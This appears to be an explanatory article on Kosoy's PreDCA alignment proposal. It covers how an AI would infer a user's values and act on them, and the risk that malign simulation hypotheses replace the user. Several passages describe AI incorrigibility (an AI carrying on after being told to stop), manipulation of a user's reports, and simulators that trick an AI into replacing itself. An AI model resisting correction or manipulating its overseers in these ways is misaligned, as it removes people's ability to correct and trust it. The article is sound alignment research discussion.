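Dropping monotonicity makes it more plausible to model a person as a physicalist agent, but people may still not be physicalists. Kosoy and Appel point out that our ancestors had no need to be, and that people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically privileged. If the universe runs Ada's program in both a red room and a green one, she may want to know which room *she* will wake up in. For a physicalist, that question has no answer beyond the fact that the universe runs both.

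In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy described three ways to combine a model of the user with a design for the AI. One uses a "transcartesian" AI, which would privilege the user's point of view instead of its own.

| User | AI | Main cost in 2023 | Without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physicalist | Human values would have to obey the monotonicity principle | The cost disappears, but people may not be physicalists |
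| Cartesian | Transcartesian | The theory was only an early sketch | No change |
| Cartesian | Physicalist | The AI would ignore the user's wish that certain programs not run | The AI could respect the wish, given a suitable translation of the user's goals |

Kosoy thought the drawback of the third combination might turn out to be small, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run the programs the user objects to. She later added a note that the first combination no longer seems to require an explanation of why human values would be monotonic, but she didn't choose among the three.

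The third combination needs a rule for turning the goals of a cartesian user into goals about computations. Kosoy and Appel's rule for selfish agents respects monotonicity by counting only the best-off copy. If the universe runs Ada's program in a pleasant room and in a painful one, only the pleasant room counts. Ogren notes that many other rules become possible without monotonicity. For example, an AI could average over the two rooms or give more weight to the worse one. Somebody has to choose the rule or find a way to infer it from Ada, and the choice could change what the AI does for her.

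Cartesian models also make it easier to satisfy people with appearances. If Ada's utility function depends only on what she observes, an AI could fulfil her wish for her daughter to be well by sending her convincing messages. Kosoy raises the same concern about a simple cartesian model in which an AI acts alongside a person and optimises that person's utility function. She calls the result an experience machine, and hopes to avoid it with a theory of values that can refer to things nobody observes. IBP already provides such a theory. This is a reason to prefer a physicalist model of the user, even if it fits human psychology less well.

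The decision affects beliefs as well as values. Kosoy's argument that the AI and its user would reach similar conclusions about the world assumes that both are physicalists.

### Identical copies

Many people believe that torturing a thousand people is much worse than torturing one. IBP can represent this when the people are different, because their lives are different computations. It has more trouble with exact copies with the same experiences, because α doesn't record how many times the universe runs a computation.

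Kosoy doesn't regard this as a defect. Besides giving the example of the two servers, she asked Filan whether running an AI on a computer with thicker wires would create more copies of it. Soto grants that she has valid philosophical arguments, but says they might not be enough. Even if she is right that the number of copies doesn't matter, users will keep many of their intuitions about it, and those intuitions will conflict with the way the AI represents values. The AI may then infer a goal that its user doesn't have.

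The boundary can also be counterintuitive. A thousand copies of a person in identical cells count once. If each cell instead has a different number on the wall where the prisoner can see it, the universe runs the person's program on a thousand different inputs, and a utility function can count each of them. Few people would say that the different numbers make the situation a thousand times worse.

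A compromise is to say that each additional copy matters, but less than the one before. An online critic argued that an infra-Bayesian agent with this view ends up with the monotonicity principle anyway. Because the agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, it assumes that countless copies of the person are already suffering somewhere, so one more makes almost no difference. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's beliefs allow for anything at all to be running somewhere, which is always the case with the original bridge transform but not necessarily with the conservative one.

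Kosoy and Appel's treatment of physical goals suggests a partial way to count copies. An agent that wants diamonds can count them inside the simulated world that it values, and Ada's utility function could likewise count the people in a simulated world, including identical ones. Her theory of people would then have to specify when there are two people rather than one, but the examples of the servers and the thick wires were supposed to show that this question has no answer. And if the universe ran that whole world twice, the second run would still add nothing to her utility.

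## How the AI acts on the values it has inferred

Once the AI has inferred a utility function for its user, it has to pursue that function better than the user could, or there would be little point in building it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this superimitation. The AI is the imitator, and it receives the policy of the user, who is the original. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, is less ambitious. The learner usually performs about as well as the person it learned from, or better only because its behaviour is less noisy.

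### How to do better than the person one learns from

The agent that collected coins in ten rooms shows why this is difficult. If it finds all ten coins, its goal is easy to infer, but an imitator cannot do better. If it misses the coin in room seven, an imitator could do better, but only by correctly guessing that the agent wanted that coin. An imitator that infers the goal "every coin except the seventh" will repeat the mistake.

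Kosoy expects the same problem in general. An imitator can presumably infer the original's utility function exactly only as the original's agency score approaches infinity, and in that limit the original is already optimal. At any finite score, inference errors might cancel the imitator's gains from optimising better. She therefore wants to give the imitator an advantage the original lacks. The original can then be close to perfect given its own means, which makes its goal clear, and the imitator can still do better because it has greater means.

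The AI may have the advantage of a wider range of actions and observations than the person. Suppose it has a camera that also sees infrared. Each of its observations corresponds to something the person could have seen, and many different infrared images correspond to the same ordinary one. The AI can translate its own history into the person's terms and then apply the person's utility function. But if Ada wants to enjoy a good dinner, the AI can satisfy the translated function by receiving the inputs that correspond to a good dinner itself, while Ada gets nothing to eat.

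In another arrangement, the AI acts alongside Ada and sees everything she sees and does. This is the experience machine, which could satisfy her with appearances. It resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together towards a goal that only the person knows, except that here the AI knows Ada's whole policy in advance. It is also unclear how anyone would build an AI that observes a person so completely.

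Even if utility functions about computations solved both problems, Kosoy would be disappointed if the imitator's advantage came only from extra inputs and outputs, because an AI that was superhuman only in its cameras and motors might not be able to compete with other AIs. She prefers to give the imitator a better computer. In the version of the theory where an agent's policy includes its use of a computer, the imitator could run the same programs faster, or run programs that the original couldn't. For example, two chess players may both want to win, but only one may have time to calculate twenty moves ahead.

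The mathematics for this doesn't exist yet. Kosoy thinks it will probably have to involve a limit in which both agents can run every computation, but the imitator approaches that limit faster.

### The 2023 specification

Kosoy's simplest version of the whole protocol has five steps:

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, find all the agents among the programs that the universe runs.
2. Identify the user among those agents.
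3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, counting under each one the utility of that hypothesis's user.

In symbols, the last step chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ζ(*i*) *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(π)

where *i* ranges over the hypotheses that have exactly one user, ζ(*i*) is the prior weight of hypothesis *i*, and *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(π) is the worst-case expected utility of π for that user. The AI makes this choice once, using its prior, but the policy it chooses can still respond differently to different evidence.

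Suppose the AI has three hypotheses, with prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It discards the third because it can't find a unique user there. In the first, Ada cares mostly about medical research, and in the second she cares mostly about wild landscapes. The AI can choose between policy A, which puts nearly everything into medicine, and policy B, which divides its efforts:

| Policy | Utility under the first hypothesis (0.5) | Utility under the second (0.3) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with the second utility doubled |
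|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5.1 | 7.2 |

With the original numbers, A scores higher than B, 5.6 to 5.1. If the AI doubles the scale of the second utility function, B scores higher, 7.2 to 6.2. Ada's behaviour can't show which scale is correct, so the AI's choice between A and B depends on the rule for setting the scales.

(The discarded hypothesis doesn't affect this comparison, even though the AI gave it a weight of 0.2. If policy A would be a disaster under that hypothesis, the disaster doesn't count against A.)

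The scales matter less if the AI can gather evidence before it commits to a decision. A policy such as "find out which hypothesis is true, then act accordingly" might score close to 10 under the first hypothesis and well above 7 under the second, which would make it the best choice on either scale. The difficulty remains for decisions that can't wait and for hypotheses that the AI can never tell apart.

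### Combining hypotheses that disagree about the user

In the 2022 version, the AI first combines the utility functions of all the human precursors within a hypothesis, then combines the results across hypotheses. Kosoy wrote that the AI would "somehow" normalise the utility functions before adding them up, but did not specify a method.

An obvious method is to rescale each function so that the worst available policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If A and B are the only policies, A scores 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and B scores the reverse. A wins by 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose we add a policy C, which puts everything into landscapes and has a utility of 0 under the first hypothesis and 8 under the second. B now scores 0.6 under the first hypothesis and about 0.83 under the second, for a weighted total of 0.55. A still gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3, so the AI switches from A to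 B because of an option it doesn't take. Other ways of normalising would behave differently, but each adds a judgement that nobody can infer from the user.

In 2022, Kosoy proposed voting as an alternative. Each hypothesis implies a ranking of the policies, and that ranking counts in proportion to the hypothesis's prior weight. The AI then chooses a maximal lottery, a random choice of policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, on average over the draw. If three equally weighted hypotheses give the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third.

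A vote uses only how each utility function ranks the policies, so changing the scale of a utility function makes no difference. But a vote also ignores how much better one policy is than another. In the example with Ada, the first hypothesis has 0.5 of the remaining 0.8, a majority, so A wins. A would still win if B were worth 9.99 under the first hypothesis and a million under the second.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the weighted sum for its simplest version, but Kosoy says this is probably not the best way to combine preferences, since it doesn't facilitate acausal trade. In acausal trade, agents who can't influence each other both benefit because each takes the other's goals into account. She suggests that the AI infer each possible user's prior beliefs as well as their utility function, then carry out Nash bargaining between all the possible users, starting from the policy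 it chose in step 5.

Nash bargaining is a standard solution from game theory. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if they fail to agree, and chooses the option with the largest product of gains over that point. If one option gives two people gains of 1.5 each, the product is 2.25. Another option that gives them gains of 2.5 and 0.5 has a product of 1.25, so Nash bargaining chooses the even split.

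Another policy may still be better for each user than the one from step 5, because in IBP a user can also care about what happens in universes other than their own, and step 5 ignores this. The step 5 policy maximises a weighted sum, so no other policy can give each user more under their own hypothesis. Suppose there are two possible users, each of whom thinks the two universes equally likely. The step 5 policy gives each user 10 in their own universe and 0 in the other, for an expected utility of 5. Another policy gives each user 9 in their own universe and 4 in the other, perhaps because some things matter a great deal to one user and very little to the other. This raises each user's expected utility to 6.5.

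Once the disagreement point is fixed, the scales don't matter, because doubling one user's utility function doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But the disagreement point comes from the weighted sum, which depends on the scales. The bargaining between the two possible Adas would start from policy A under one scale and from policy B under the other, and policy B is much better for the Ada who loves landscapes. So Nash bargaining makes trade possible but doesn't settle how to normalise the utility functions.

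### What it means for the AI to be aligned

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned, at least approximately, if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. Kosoy argues that if Ada is deciding which AI to run, her rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility given her utility function and beliefs, because she has no other beliefs to choose with.

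The AI can use knowledge that Ada lacks, even though it judges its actions by her beliefs. Suppose she is ill and can take only one of two medicines. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the red one is the cure and a 40% chance that the blue one is. If she chooses for herself, she takes the red one and expects a 60% chance of recovery. The AI has a test that identifies the right medicine 90% of the time. By Ada's beliefs, an AI that runs the test and follows the result has a 90% chance of curing her, so she should prefer it to an AI that hands her the red medicine. The AI may well give her the blue one, which she thought less likely to work, because it started from her beliefs and then saw evidence she hadn't seen.

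To explain why someone would trust an AI that is cleverer than they are, Kosoy prefers to say that the person is good at both finding and judging plans but lacks some of the AI's actions and observations, including the use of a powerful computer. For example, somebody who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search knows that it is a good move without having to understand why. She also considered the explanation that people are good at judging plans but bad at finding them. She found it inadequate because people are often bad at judging plans too, and because an AI that infers someone's goals from their actions has to assume that they are reasonably good at finding plans.

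In this example the extra evidence is purely mathematical, so Kosoy expects the formal version to need infra-Bayesianism, with Knightian uncertainty about the computer's outputs. A reader agreed that this was the better model but wouldn't want an AI to use it when inferring their values. Missing information isn't people's only limitation, and an AI that assumes it is will misinterpret some of their choices.

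The criterion uses the user's beliefs as they are, including the bad ones. If Ada were certain that the test was worthless, running it would add nothing according to her beliefs, and an AI that started with the same certainty could not change its mind, however many test results it saw.

The specification also differs from the criterion, because step 5 uses the AI's prior where the criterion uses the user's beliefs. Kosoy hopes to resolve this difference by proving that the two will come to agree.

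### Whether the AI would let people correct it

Once an AI that follows the specification is sure it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as their inferred utility function demands. If Ada tells it to stop, it does so only when stopping serves the utility function it has inferred for her. While it is unsure what she values, it has good reason to listen, because her objection is useful evidence about her. Once it is confident, it may conclude that she is making a mistake and carry on. Kosoy named this "inherent incorrigibility" as one of her main concerns about the 2022 version.

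Corrigibility usually means that an AI doesn't resist when its designers try to modify it. Kosoy doubts that this is a natural concept, and expects it to be hard to formalise and therefore hard to build. Designers want to be able to modify an AI mainly because they may have made a mistake that left it misaligned. But she argues that they could also have made a mistake that ruined its corrigibility. So they have to assume that some parts of the design are free of errors, and corrigibility has a definite meaning only once they have said which parts.

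She adds that a corrigible AI could still cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the problem. An AI that resists modification could in theory always do the right thing, though she calls resistance an enormous red flag in practice.

A reader replied that people who care about corrigibility may think a few simple properties would be enough for it, while nobody yet knows what to ask for from alignment. This is a reasonable answer to the regress, because designers can make mistakes in any specification but are less likely to make them in a short one. Kosoy answered that this wasn't why researchers had introduced the concept, but that doesn't settle whether corrigibility is the easier target.

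Her more practical suggestion in 2022 was to use interpretability tools, which let people understand what is going on inside an AI. With good enough tools, the designers might be able to check whom the AI had identified as its user and what values it had inferred for that person before letting it act. She thought such tools could ease the concern, but that how to get them for PreDCA needed more thought.

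### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy also suggested combining PreDCA with her earlier Hippocratic principle, under which an AI shouldn't make things worse than if the user handled them alone, in expectation according to the user's beliefs. If Ada is deciding whether to run such an AI or keep thinking about better designs, running it should be at least as good, because the AI must do no worse than she would by thinking alone.

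In the formal version, the user and the AI share one set of controls, and the AI decides at each moment which of them acts. For every time *T* at which somebody might measure the outcome, the principle requires

E<sub>υ∼ζ</sub>[max(0, *V*<sub>user</sub>(υ, *T*) − *V*<sub>AI</sub>(υ, *T*))] ≤ ε

Here υ is a possible universe drawn from the AI's prior ζ, and ε is a small number. *V*<sub>user</sub> is the expected value of the outcome to the user if the user acts alone, and *V*<sub>AI</sub> is the same quantity if the AI follows its policy. The maximum with 0 means that gains in one universe can't offset losses in another. If two universes are equally likely, and the AI would improve things by 10 in one and worsen them by 4 in the other, the average change is a gain of 3. But the gain counts as 0, so the expected loss is 2, and the principle forbids the policy unless ε is at least 2.

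An AI can always satisfy the principle by leaving everything to the user. To show that it can do better, Kosoy sketched a protocol for a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against dangerous AI. The user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail by various future dates if they carry on alone. The danger is that the AI will learn to make the reports more optimistic without making success more likely, for instance by manipulating the user.

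The protocol limits this danger with quantilisation. The AI considers what the user might do anyway and picks at random from the best fraction φ of those options, rather than searching for the plan that produces the best report. If the user's own behaviour would corrupt the reports with probability δ, the AI's choice does so with probability at most δ/φ. For example, with a 1% chance of corruption and a choice from the best fifth, the risk is at most 5%.

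For a difficult task, this wouldn't be enough if the AI planned everything at once, because the user would probably fail alone, and many of the plans that seemed to succeed might really be cases of corruption. But even a user who expects to fail eventually rarely expects to fail in the next hour, so the AI makes one short manoeuvre, returns to the user's normal behaviour, waits for a new report, and repeats. Kosoy compares the result to a chess player whose AI keeps finding short sequences of moves that lead to positions the player recognises as good. The pair would play much better than the player alone, but worse than an AI that simply tried to win, so such a system might lose to an unconstrained rival.

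A Hippocratic AI would also tend not to resist correction. It may resist only if it can conclude with high confidence, and not merely on average, that resisting does no harm. If the correction is an improvement and the AI's information about the user is reliable, the AI shouldn't be able to conclude this.

The information must be reliable but may be incomplete, so the principle is more useful against ignorance than against confident error. If PreDCA is sure it has understood the user but has identified the wrong one or misread the right one, it will calculate *V* with the wrong values, and a policy that harms Ada may appear to cause no loss. Kosoy proposed the combination to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. The 2023 specification does not include the principle among its steps, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions it only as a weak form of corrigibility that might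 be feasible.

### Whether one person's values would be locked in

PreDCA uses the values the user had before the AI could influence them, and an AI that maximises a fixed utility function has no reason to let that function change. If the AI becomes powerful enough, Ada's values on the morning she sat down at the terminal could shape the world for a very long time. People often illustrate this by imagining that the Romans had made their morals permanent.

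Soto thinks the result would be less crude than that. If the user wants future people to make their own decisions, the user's utility function includes that preference, and the AI would act on it. But he expects the choice of user to have subtler lasting effects. He attributes PreDCA's approach to Kosoy's pessimism about proposals that leave the hard decisions to future humanity. He says she thinks some lock-in is inevitable, so she is looking for the best one.

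Kosoy answered that lock-in isn't a meaningful concern. Soto took this to mean that she cares about satisfying her current preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity, and sees no other standard for judging whether the future is better. He agreed, but thought most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, would not. She replied that most of them are confused about ethics.

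On this view, the example of the Romans is a weaker argument than it seems, because we are judging by our own morals when we are glad that the Romans couldn't make theirs permanent. If Ada thinks her moral views could improve, then she already values whatever would improve them, such as argument and experience, and an AI that served her well would let her views change in response.

That is a good answer for Ada, provided the AI notices her wish to be open to correction. The wish may show up in only a few of the things she does or thinks, and the inference rule will leave it out if it explains too little of her policy to justify the extra bits needed to describe it. The answer is less reassuring for everyone else, since their values affect what the AI does only to the extent that Ada cares about them or the AI finds a reason to cooperate with those people on her behalf.

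## Simulation hypotheses that could replace the user with someone else

Under each hypothesis about the world, an AI using PreDCA identifies a user and takes its goal from that user, so a false hypothesis can give it a false goal. Evidence eventually contradicts most false hypotheses. However, a hypothesis that another agent is simulating everything the AI sees will fit the evidence for as long as the simulation matches reality. An AI that believed this hypothesis might mistake the simulator for its user, or it might serve the right user but act on false expectations that the simulator had planted.

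### Why a simplicity prior might favour simulators

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the original argument in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, AIXI's simplicity prior over all programs. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could guess that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. To influence those decisions, they could work out what data that person probably has and write the same data somewhere in their own universe where a short rule would find it. The program for their universe, together with that rule, is then a hypothesis that predicts the data correctly, and its later predictions are whatever the beings choose to write next.

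Kosoy explained to Filan why a cartesian AI might prefer such a hypothesis to the true one. The true hypothesis needs long bridge rules to get from quantum fields to the pixels of one particular camera. The simulators can write their output in the simplest physical quantities they control, such as their equivalent of electron spins. The true hypothesis also has to include the arbitrary fact that the observer is this AI rather than a clump of dust in outer space, whereas the simulators chose this AI because it was worth influencing. With invented numbers, the description lengths in bits might be as follows:

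| What the hypothesis has to specify | True hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of the universe | 400 | 400 |
| Where the AI's inputs are and how to read them | 300 | 100 |
| Which AI the simulators picked | – | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 600 |

The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2<sup>100</sup> times as large, a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Camera footage can't reduce this factor while both hypotheses predict the same footage. (Kosoy also used 100 bits as an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure.)

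Once the AI believes it is in a simulation, the simulators control what it expects to happen. In Kosoy's example, it expects something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program and something horrible if it doesn't. It replaces itself, and nothing wonderful happens. This refutes the hypothesis, but the new program is already running and does what the simulators want. Some threats are never tested, because an AI that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed.

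This problem can arise even if nobody is simulating us. A reader told Soto that the exercise was pointless because no safety proposal could survive if we really lived in an adversary's simulation. Soto replied that the worry was about what the AI would come to believe. Without any simulator, the AI's prior could still lead it to believe that it was in a simulation, and any irreversible action it then took would affect the real world.

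### Whether the argument works

Christiano retold the argument about five years later in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In this version, a very old civilisation discovers that its physics is a tiny program and spends a small part of its resources on influencing whoever might be running it. Even if the civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying this, that adds just 7 bits or so to the hypothesis's complexity.

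Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe anybody reads. If all the possibilities look alike to them, intelligence can't make their guesses better than the true odds. Christiano answered that they can write in many places at once, such as the results of extreme high-energy experiments or star-sized clumps of matter, and ignore places they can't control. A camera on Earth has no such advantage, since nobody designed it to be easy to find from the laws of physics. This seems a good answer to the claim that effort can't help, but it doesn't establish how many bits the effort would save.

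The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that nobody can compute the universal prior. Kosoy thinks an AI is still vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, describes the world from its own point of view, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators in other universes would want. David Matolcsi (2024) likewise argues, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, that the universal prior contributes little to the argument and that a more general version is easier to understand.

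A theorem also seems to count against Christiano's argument, but it doesn't rule the argument out. Given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as any computable method in any computable world, so simulators who kept making false predictions would lose their influence. But the theorem doesn't apply when the world reacts to the predictor's output, as it does for any AI that acts. It also allows some early mistakes, and a single irreversible one would be enough for the simulators.

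In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. A reasoner that uses the universal prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about. Wyeth thinks this mistake might let an attacker exploit the reasoner, though he still has many reservations about whether the attack would work. The argument is far from settled, but a designer would need a strong reason to ignore it, because the attack would need to succeed only once.

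To stop the AI from acting on such reasoning, a reader suggested to Kosoy that it look for plans that seem good in every respect and ask its supervisor when it can't find one. Similarly, a person should distrust an abstract theory that tells them to stab their family. Kosoy replied that an AI that paused at every small conflict would always be paused. If the designers let it overrule small doubts, the simulators would still succeed, because the true hypothesis looks like an astronomically small doubt to a cartesian AI. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* also mentions an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. To build one, the designers would need to know a lot about which universes produce simulators and what those simulators want, which Kosoy thinks might be very difficult in practice.

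### What a view from outside changes

Kosoy prefers to remove the AI's privileged viewpoint. She illustrates the problem with a story about wizards who summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being learns the world's laws, and nothing about them suggests a simulation. But it wonders why it is itself rather than a village milkmaid. A simulation would explain this very well, since simulators would want to influence the world's most powerful mind and would have no reason to bother with a milkmaid. The being concludes that simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

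A physicalist AI doesn't need this explanation, because its hypotheses don't single out an observer. In the table above, the true hypothesis no longer requires 300 bits for the AI's inputs and takes only 400 bits, so the simulation hypothesis loses its main advantage. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also predicts that a physicalist AI will give such hypotheses little credence.

This weakens simulation hypotheses but doesn't rule them out. A physicalist AI would still have to take such a hypothesis seriously if simulators in a universe with shorter laws than ours had some reason to run our world.

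A cartesian AI might discover physicalism by itself, as one of its hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that this could reduce the problem, but she has also suggested that it might lead to a worse one. The hypothesis would itself be an agent with its own goal, which could be very different from what the AI's designers wanted.

### Discarding hypotheses with a malign precursor

As a further defence, the 2022 version of PreDCA filters out any hypothesis with a malign precursor. A simulator counts as a precursor because it could have prevented the AI's code from running in that hypothesis by not starting the simulation.

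Soto doubted that any classifier would be good enough to catch the simulators. The AI has to search an enormous number of hypotheses to find the true one, and this also gives simulators an enormous number of ways to avoid detection. He suspected that removing the bad hypotheses might be as hard as searching through possible AI programs for a safe one, which is the problem PreDCA is supposed to avoid.

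Kosoy answered with an analogy from cryptography, where some protocols resist all of the countless possible attacks on a message, given widely believed assumptions about which calculations are hard. Soto accepted that the variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. Still, cryptographers begin with an exact definition of what an attacker can do, and nobody has given one for a malign precursor. The analogy suits Kosoy's second defence better, because that defence is supposed to become a theorem.

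### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

In 2022 Kosoy suggested that PreDCA might be safe from malign hypotheses without any filter. The suggestion rests on what *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. This informal conjecture holds that two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Its terms still need exact definitions.

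This is modeled on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two people with the same prior can't disagree about something if their opinions are common knowledge between them. Cartesian agents don't meet the theorem's conditions even if their priors look identical on paper, because each prior refers to its owner's own actions and observations. If Alice and Bob are both cartesian and Alice is much more influential, she has more reason to think that somebody is simulating her. Even if Bob also comes to believe he is in a simulation, he will probably imagine different simulators, ones with a reason to care about him.

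Now suppose that Alice and Bob are both physicalists, and that simulators in some universe A want to reproduce Alice's point of view. Alice observes Bob closely, so they have to simulate him too, running his program on the inputs he would receive in her company. Bob cares only about where his program runs and what inputs it receives, so he expects to find himself in this simulation even though the simulators made it for Alice. Universe A explains his experience as well as it explains hers, so Alice and Bob should give it similar credence.

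If the AI takes the role of Alice and its user, Ada, takes the role of Bob, every hypothesis the AI settles on should contain Ada in close contact with the AI, so the AI should recognise her as its user. Its beliefs should also match hers, apart from differences due to its better reasoning. This would satisfy the part of Kosoy's alignment criterion that concerns beliefs. The AI could still accept a simulation hypothesis if the evidence and their shared prior favoured it. In that case, Ada ought to believe it too, and the AI would be acting reasonably by her standards even if they were both wrong.

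The 2022 note lists the conditions under which Kosoy thought agreement was plausible:

- The two agents share one physical universe.
- They are in close causal contact, so that each can see what the other sees.
- Neither has a privileged place in the universe.
- They start from similar or compatible priors.
- Perhaps they also have similar utility functions.

Close contact is easiest to arrange at the beginning, when the AI and Ada are alone in a room. Later the AI may read millions of documents that she never sees, and it's unclear how long they would continue to share most of their evidence. The third condition requires Ada to be a physicalist, but people may not be physicalists.

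Kosoy compares the difference between Ada's prior and the AI's to the difference between two programming languages, and hopes that a short program could translate between them. If the AI could always recover from its mistakes, the difference wouldn't matter in the long run, because evidence would eventually outweigh it. But the real world contains traps, mistakes that nobody can undo, so the difference could matter. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that PreDCA might have to make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

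The last condition would make the argument circular. The AI is supposed to get Ada's utility function by first reaching the right beliefs about her, but with this condition, the theorem guarantees that it will reach those beliefs only if it already has her utility function. Kosoy recognised that this might make the whole thing "a useless tautology".

She also saw a possible solution in a result about the prisoner's dilemma, where two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic by Martin Löb implies that both proofs exist, so the programs cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for the other. A similar argument might show that the AI and the user reach the same goal together, but so far this is only an analogy.

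The 2023 wording of the conjecture doesn't mention utility functions, but nobody has shown that the condition is unnecessary, and there is reason to think it might matter. According to a footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, IBP has no real rule for updating beliefs, so an agent's later beliefs are well defined only through its behaviour. Behaviour also depends on an agent's goals, which makes it hard to compare the beliefs of two agents with different goals.

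As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof of the conjecture, even for a simplified case. A year after Kosoy and Appel published IBP, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems. Her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several new results, including a solution to the monotonicity problem and an interpretation of quantum mechanics, but no agreement theorem. The funding page for Kosoy's research group lists its main areas of work as compositional learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Work on interactions might produce an agreement theorem, but the page doesn't list one as a goal.

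### Simulators that move closer than the user

Soto raised a more specific objection to how the AI identifies its user, which depends on how quickly an agent and the AI can respond to each other, measured on the AI's own timeline. A simulator can pause the simulation, read what the AI has just printed, think for a year, and change some microscopic detail before restarting it. No time has passed for the AI, so the simulator could interact with it more quickly than Ada does, and the AI would choose the simulator as its user.

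Kosoy's threshold rule prevents this. Both Ada and the simulator are within the threshold, so the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis. Kosoy acknowledged that the rule is still a kind of filter, though a simpler one than classifying precursors.

Soto then asked whether the simulator could also push Ada outside the threshold, which would leave the simulator as the only user. Kosoy said no, because the simulation has to match the world the AI observes or the evidence will refute it. So it has to compute how Ada and the AI respond to each other, and can't weaken the connection between them.

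Soto thought this held only if the AI knew every detail of its surroundings. The AI can't see most of what happens in Ada's brain, so a simulator could make small changes there that slightly delay her responses. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave Ada within the threshold. For example, if she normally responds in half a second and the threshold is two seconds, the simulator would have to add more than a second and a half to exceed it, and a delay that long would be easy to detect on camera.

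That answer seems right as long as the threshold leaves a good margin. But a larger margin makes it more likely that another person or an animal will count as a second user in the true hypothesis, which limits how large the designers can make it.

### A rough copy of the user

Kosoy then raised a harder case herself. A simulator might not need to simulate Ada in full. It might be enough to reproduce her visible behaviour with a rough copy that the AI doesn't recognise as an agent. If the simulator keeps itself outside the threshold, the AI finds no user and discards the hypothesis. If the simulator is within the threshold, the AI finds exactly one user, and it's the wrong one:

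| How the simulation represents Ada | Simulator within the threshold? | Users the AI finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | No | Ada | The AI serves Ada, perhaps with false expectations |
| In full | Yes | Ada and the simulator | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| As a rough copy | No | None | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| As a rough copy | Yes | The simulator | The AI serves the simulator |

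The rough copy also undermines the Alice and Bob argument. Bob expects to find himself in Alice's simulation because it runs his program. If it runs only a rough copy that looks like him, he has no reason to expect to be there, and he and Alice may reach different conclusions.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doubts that such a copy would be good enough, because the AI must be unable to distinguish it from the real person. A puppet might pass for Ada during a short conversation about the weather, but it would have much more trouble over several months with an AI that could ask anything and was trying to learn how she thinks. However, the simulator only has to keep up the deception until the AI does something irreversible, which may take less time than that.

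Kosoy suggested widening the definition of an agent so that rough copies also count as possible users. The AI would then find two users in the last row of the table and discard the hypothesis. But in the third row it would find one user, the puppet, and might infer its goals from a copy that lacks some of Ada's values. Kosoy also considered the possibility that any copy good enough to count as a rough agent must be a real agent with a similar loss function, which would remove the problem. She said settling these details would probably take more mathematics.

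### Optimisers outside the hypotheses

A machine-learning system can develop a mesa-optimiser, a part that pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In 2022 Kosoy argued that PreDCA would turn this problem into the problem of simulation hypotheses. The AI learns only its hypotheses and then calculates a policy from them. She suspected that this calculation couldn't create a new optimiser because it involves no learning. Any unwanted optimiser would then have to be part of a hypothesis, and any plausible physicalist hypothesis that contained one would look like a malign simulation hypothesis.

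She added that many current systems don't separate learning from calculation so neatly. If a system also learns to estimate how good each situation is, for example, those estimates should count as part of the hypothesis.

Soto objected that an optimiser could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. If the AI checked every possible hypothesis, the procedure would be too simple to contain one. But a practical AI would need shortcuts, and an optimiser might arise in them if they were complicated. The optimiser could favour hypotheses that described Ada almost correctly, with a small error that changed what the AI did. The filter and the user test might both miss such a hypothesis, because it would contain no simulator and would have Ada as its user.

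Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that, as a mathematical fact, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. It wouldn't rely on a collection of shortcuts. Researchers have already proved similar theorems for some simpler methods, such as support vector machines, which learn to sort data into classes. If nobody could prove one for PreDCA's algorithm, Kosoy said, there should at least be a well-supported conjecture. Soto said this cleared up his main misunderstanding.

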